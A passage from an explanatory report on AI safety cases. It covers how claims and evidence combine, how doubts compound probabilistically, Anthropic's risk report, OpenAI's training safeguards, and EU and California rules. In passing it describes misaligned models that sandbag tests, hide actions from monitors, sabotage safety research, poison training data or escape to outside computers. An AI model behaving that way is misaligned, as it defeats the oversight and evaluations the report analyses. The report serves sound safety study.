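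For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that it credited to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings but took binding action on only one.

The 86% includes cases where a company quietly fixed a problem, so it is not the share of findings that companies ignored. But readers can't distinguish those cases from ones where the company did nothing, so an outside test adds little to public confidence unless the company explains what it did about the results.

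### How a safety case joins claims and evidence

Many of these problems are missing steps between a test result and a decision, and a safety case is a way of writing those steps down. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular context. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims until each has its own evidence, and states the assumptions that connect them. A reader who disagrees can then point to the step they dispute.

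A safety claim is about a model in a particular context, so a company's argument that a model is safe behind its filters doesn't apply to the same model released with downloadable weights.

A safety case for a frontier AI model can rest on an inability argument (the model lacks a dangerous capability), a control argument (safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability), or an alignment argument (the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful). The rule-out argument discussed throughout this report is an inability argument.

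Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list assumptions that an inability argument needs. In the same year, Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. It leads from risk models (accounts of how an attacker might cause harm) to proxy tasks, then to the conditions of each test, and finally to the results. Putting the two together, a company could argue as follows that a model cannot break into a well-defended company network without expert help:

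| Claim | Possible evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has identified every realistic way in | Advice from professional testers, records of real break-ins | The model talks a supplier's help desk into resetting a password, which nobody had considered |
| Every way in requires a skill that a practice task tests | Expert analysis of each route | An attacker buys a stolen password and no longer needs the skill |
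| Testers drew out as much ability as an attacker could | Good tools, further training, a large token budget | Someone publishes better tools a month later |
| The model really failed the practice tasks | Scores, confidence bounds, success by a positive control | The grader missed successes, or the model was sandbagging |
| The tested model is the one people will use | Records of every change since the test | The company trained the model further before release |

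The claims about routes to harm, necessary skills and elicitation come from Barnett and Thiergart. They think a company could justify these claims for misuse by people, although it would need experts who understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They don't see how anyone could currently justify the claims for models that act on their own, because such a model might notice a route that no human has considered or succeed without the skill tested.

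An argument about the next model needs more assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart list seven, including that easier "precursor" skills appear before dangerous ones, that the gap between them is wide enough for testers to notice, and that forecasts based on the tests are accurate. In 2024, they thought companies might be able to track everything that goes into a model's capabilities, but that nobody could robustly justify assuming the gap is wide enough. The forecasting errors of early 2026 support their doubts.

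### How doubts add up

Suppose experts consider each of the five claims in the table 95% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false, 5 × 5% = 25%, so the chance that all five are true is at least 75%.

That figure is a guaranteed minimum however the claims are related. If they are independent, the probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If a single cause would make them all fail together, the probability could be as high as 95%. To guarantee 95% for the whole argument, the experts would need to be 99% sure of each claim. Adding seven claims about the next model, each also held with 95% confidence, would lower the guaranteed minimum for all twelve to 40%.

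The 75% is the probability that the argument holds, not that the model is safe, because the model may be harmless even if a claim is false. If the model is certainly safe when all five claims are true, and has a 10% chance of being dangerous when any of them is false, the probability of danger is at most 2.5%. Effective safeguards would still be needed at 2.5% if a missed danger is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary precaution, because precautions are then justified above a probability of about 1%.

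A writer can make a case look stronger by merging claims. For example, "Our tests were adequate" combines at least three premises from the table. Stating them separately can make the existing doubts harder to overlook without adding new ones.

Separate arguments for the same conclusion can make a safety case stronger. If an inability argument and a control argument each have a 25% chance of failing and share no assumptions, the chance that both fail is only about 6%. In practice, such arguments often share assumptions. For example, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and a test that is valid only if the model tries its best both depend on the model not hiding anything.

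### The claims in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains an argument of this kind about misaligned models. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe, among them sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and escaping to computers outside the company's control. It divides the harm that misaligned models could cause through these pathways by type of misalignment. For each type, the risk is the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause if unchecked and by the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Anthropic rates most of these factors in words:

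| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if unchecked | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations only | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with chance) | Low |

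The argument also depends on the claims that the eight pathways include every important one and that nobody is likely to have deliberately trained a model to be dangerous. Anthropic's evidence for the first claim is largely that it tried hard to think of other pathways.

Several of these ratings depend on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic has seen no severe, widespread misalignment in earlier models, but this is reassuring only if it would have detected such misalignment. It also argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to cause harm, and that the company would notice at least one. A model that could hide its actions well would undermine both arguments.

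Because of this dependence, multiplying the factors can understate the risk. Suppose the claim about covert capabilities is 90% likely to be true. If it is true, Anthropic's judgements that hidden misalignment is absent and that its safeguards would work each have an independent 2% chance of being wrong. If it is false, each has an independent 50% chance. Averaged over the two cases, each judgement has a 6.8% chance of being wrong. Multiplying 6.8% by 6.8% gives a 0.5% chance that both are wrong, but the correct figure is 2.5%, about five times higher. Nearly all of that 2.5% comes from the case in which the claim is false and the model can hide.

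Anthropic admits to several weak points. It relies more on hidden misalignment across a wide range of situations being improbable than on being able to contain it. The Hugging Face break-in made it less confident in an argument based on experiments with deliberately misaligned models. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed AISI's records of the tests in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it was in earlier reports because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer register improvements in capability.

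Anthropic also disclosed in the report that the classifiers it introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Tests of the classifiers' accuracy could not have revealed this gap, so a complete safety case needs a separate claim that the safeguards cover all use of the model, supported by operating records. Zvi Mowshowitz found some of the report's disclosures alarming but credits Anthropic with publishing much that it did not have to.

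### OpenAI's guidelines for continuing training

A safety case can also support a decision about training, before the finished model exists. In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for its frontier training runs. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. OpenAI had already applied the idea informally that summer, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs and tests.

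The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and investigations of misalignment incidents. The technical safeguards have three parts, as 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- **Alignment during training.** People and programs check the training data, and AI agents look for tasks on which a model could cheat its way to a high score. Researchers also track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
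- **Containment.** Engineers put several layers of security around the model's test environment, and testers keep attacking them. The company stores records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The monitors must reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run stops automatically.

This is mostly a control argument, so it could apply to a model that OpenAI had already rated Critical. The argument still depends partly on what the model can do, since monitors designed for known misbehaviour may miss misbehaviour that is new or well hidden.

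Once the training team has written its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents the results in a "dissent report." The team must respond to the report. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the training run.

Giving each reviewer a veto stops more bad runs but also blocks more good ones. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound case. If any one of them can stop the run, 12.5% of flawed cases get through and 27% of sound ones fail. If stopping the run required a majority, 50% of flawed cases would get through and about 3% of sound ones would fail. Vetoes are a reasonable choice when a dangerous run would be much worse than a delay. The real reviewers are less independent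 because they read the same documents and work for the same company.

OpenAI also plans to share the safety cases with internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to check them. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate a case, such as a new security hole, the company is supposed to pause all affected runs. It intends to publish the results of its investigations into serious incidents. OpenAI is reportedly still putting these guidelines into practice. Until it has completed several cases under them, there will be no record of how often a dissent report changes a plan or a leader uses a veto.

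### What the law requires

The EU AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, about four times what testers had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where relevant to the risk, evaluation teams should also get the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), information about training data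 and past test results. They have to examine whether safeguards hold up under attack. Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code to mean that, before release, evaluators probably need at least black-box access to model versions with few safeguards, including the models' written reasoning, but they expect disagreement about what counts as appropriate.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use internally, and a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. According to TensorFeed, a website about AI, the report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment, and the role of any outside evaluators. TensorFeed also mentions a $500 million revenue threshold for coverage.

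Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, about half the cost of the laboratory trial with 153 beginners. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A firm promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the fine gives companies a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". Stelling and colleagues found such vague wording in most of the frameworks they scored, including in passages about pausing development.

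OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit both the Code and SB 53. Neither sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using those cases to check compliance with future regulation.

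### When a good argument is poor evidence

A safety case can also make weak evidence more persuasive than it should be. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. They worry this is less true now that companies work under time pressure and AI models can write coherent documents that nobody fully understands.

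Suppose a company could write a convincing safety case for 95% of its safe models and 80% of its dangerous ones. If a model were initially equally likely to be safe or dangerous, reading a convincing case should lower the probability of danger only from 50% to 46%. Suppose an independent reviewer then rejects three-quarters of the convincing cases for dangerous models and a tenth of those for safe ones. A case that survives this review lowers the probability to 19%. Most of the evidence comes from the reviewer's ability to find mistakes, so a reviewer who approves every case adds no evidence.

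Barrett and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should also have to show that they understand the decision. Each would write a short statement and show that they can explain the argument, reason from it, predict how the system will behave, challenge the case and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They designed tests of understanding but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers.

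Independent review has begun on a small scale. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and wrote that its doubt about hidden reasoning slightly reduced its confidence in the report's conclusion. It also recommended additional tests and better tracking of incidents. The report's structure made it easier for METR to separate its disagreement with one step from its view of the overall risk.

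A reviewer can also examine evidence that a company won't publish. Anthropic redacted an appendix from its February 2026 report. To review the report's section on automated research, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Such a review lets outsiders rely on someone other than the company. But METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to see the material, and a company can usually decide what to do about a reviewer's objections. Casper and colleagues compare AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal rules for access, responses, repairs and follow-up checks.

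Barnett and Thiergart argue that a company shouldn't use tests as evidence that a model is safe unless it can justify the assumptions behind those tests. They propose that companies publish their assumptions where it is safe to do so, that independent experts assess them, and that regulators be able to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think nobody can currently justify the main assumptions for models that act on their own, so their rule could stop frontier development even when no test had found a danger. A developer could respond that containment and monitoring make the risk acceptable without showing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, but it would then have to justify its assumptions about those safeguards.

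Kaur suggests a more limited check: if researchers could calculate how far each piece of evidence can reasonably change someone's mind, they could reject any safety case whose stated confidence exceeds what all its evidence together allows. Kaur isn't sure this would work for real cases, which mix numbers with expert judgement, but the calculation is simple for a single sampled test. In the earlier example, a clean test of 520 prompts left a 44% probability that the model misbehaved at the higher of two rates, and no safety case could justify a lower figure without other evidence.
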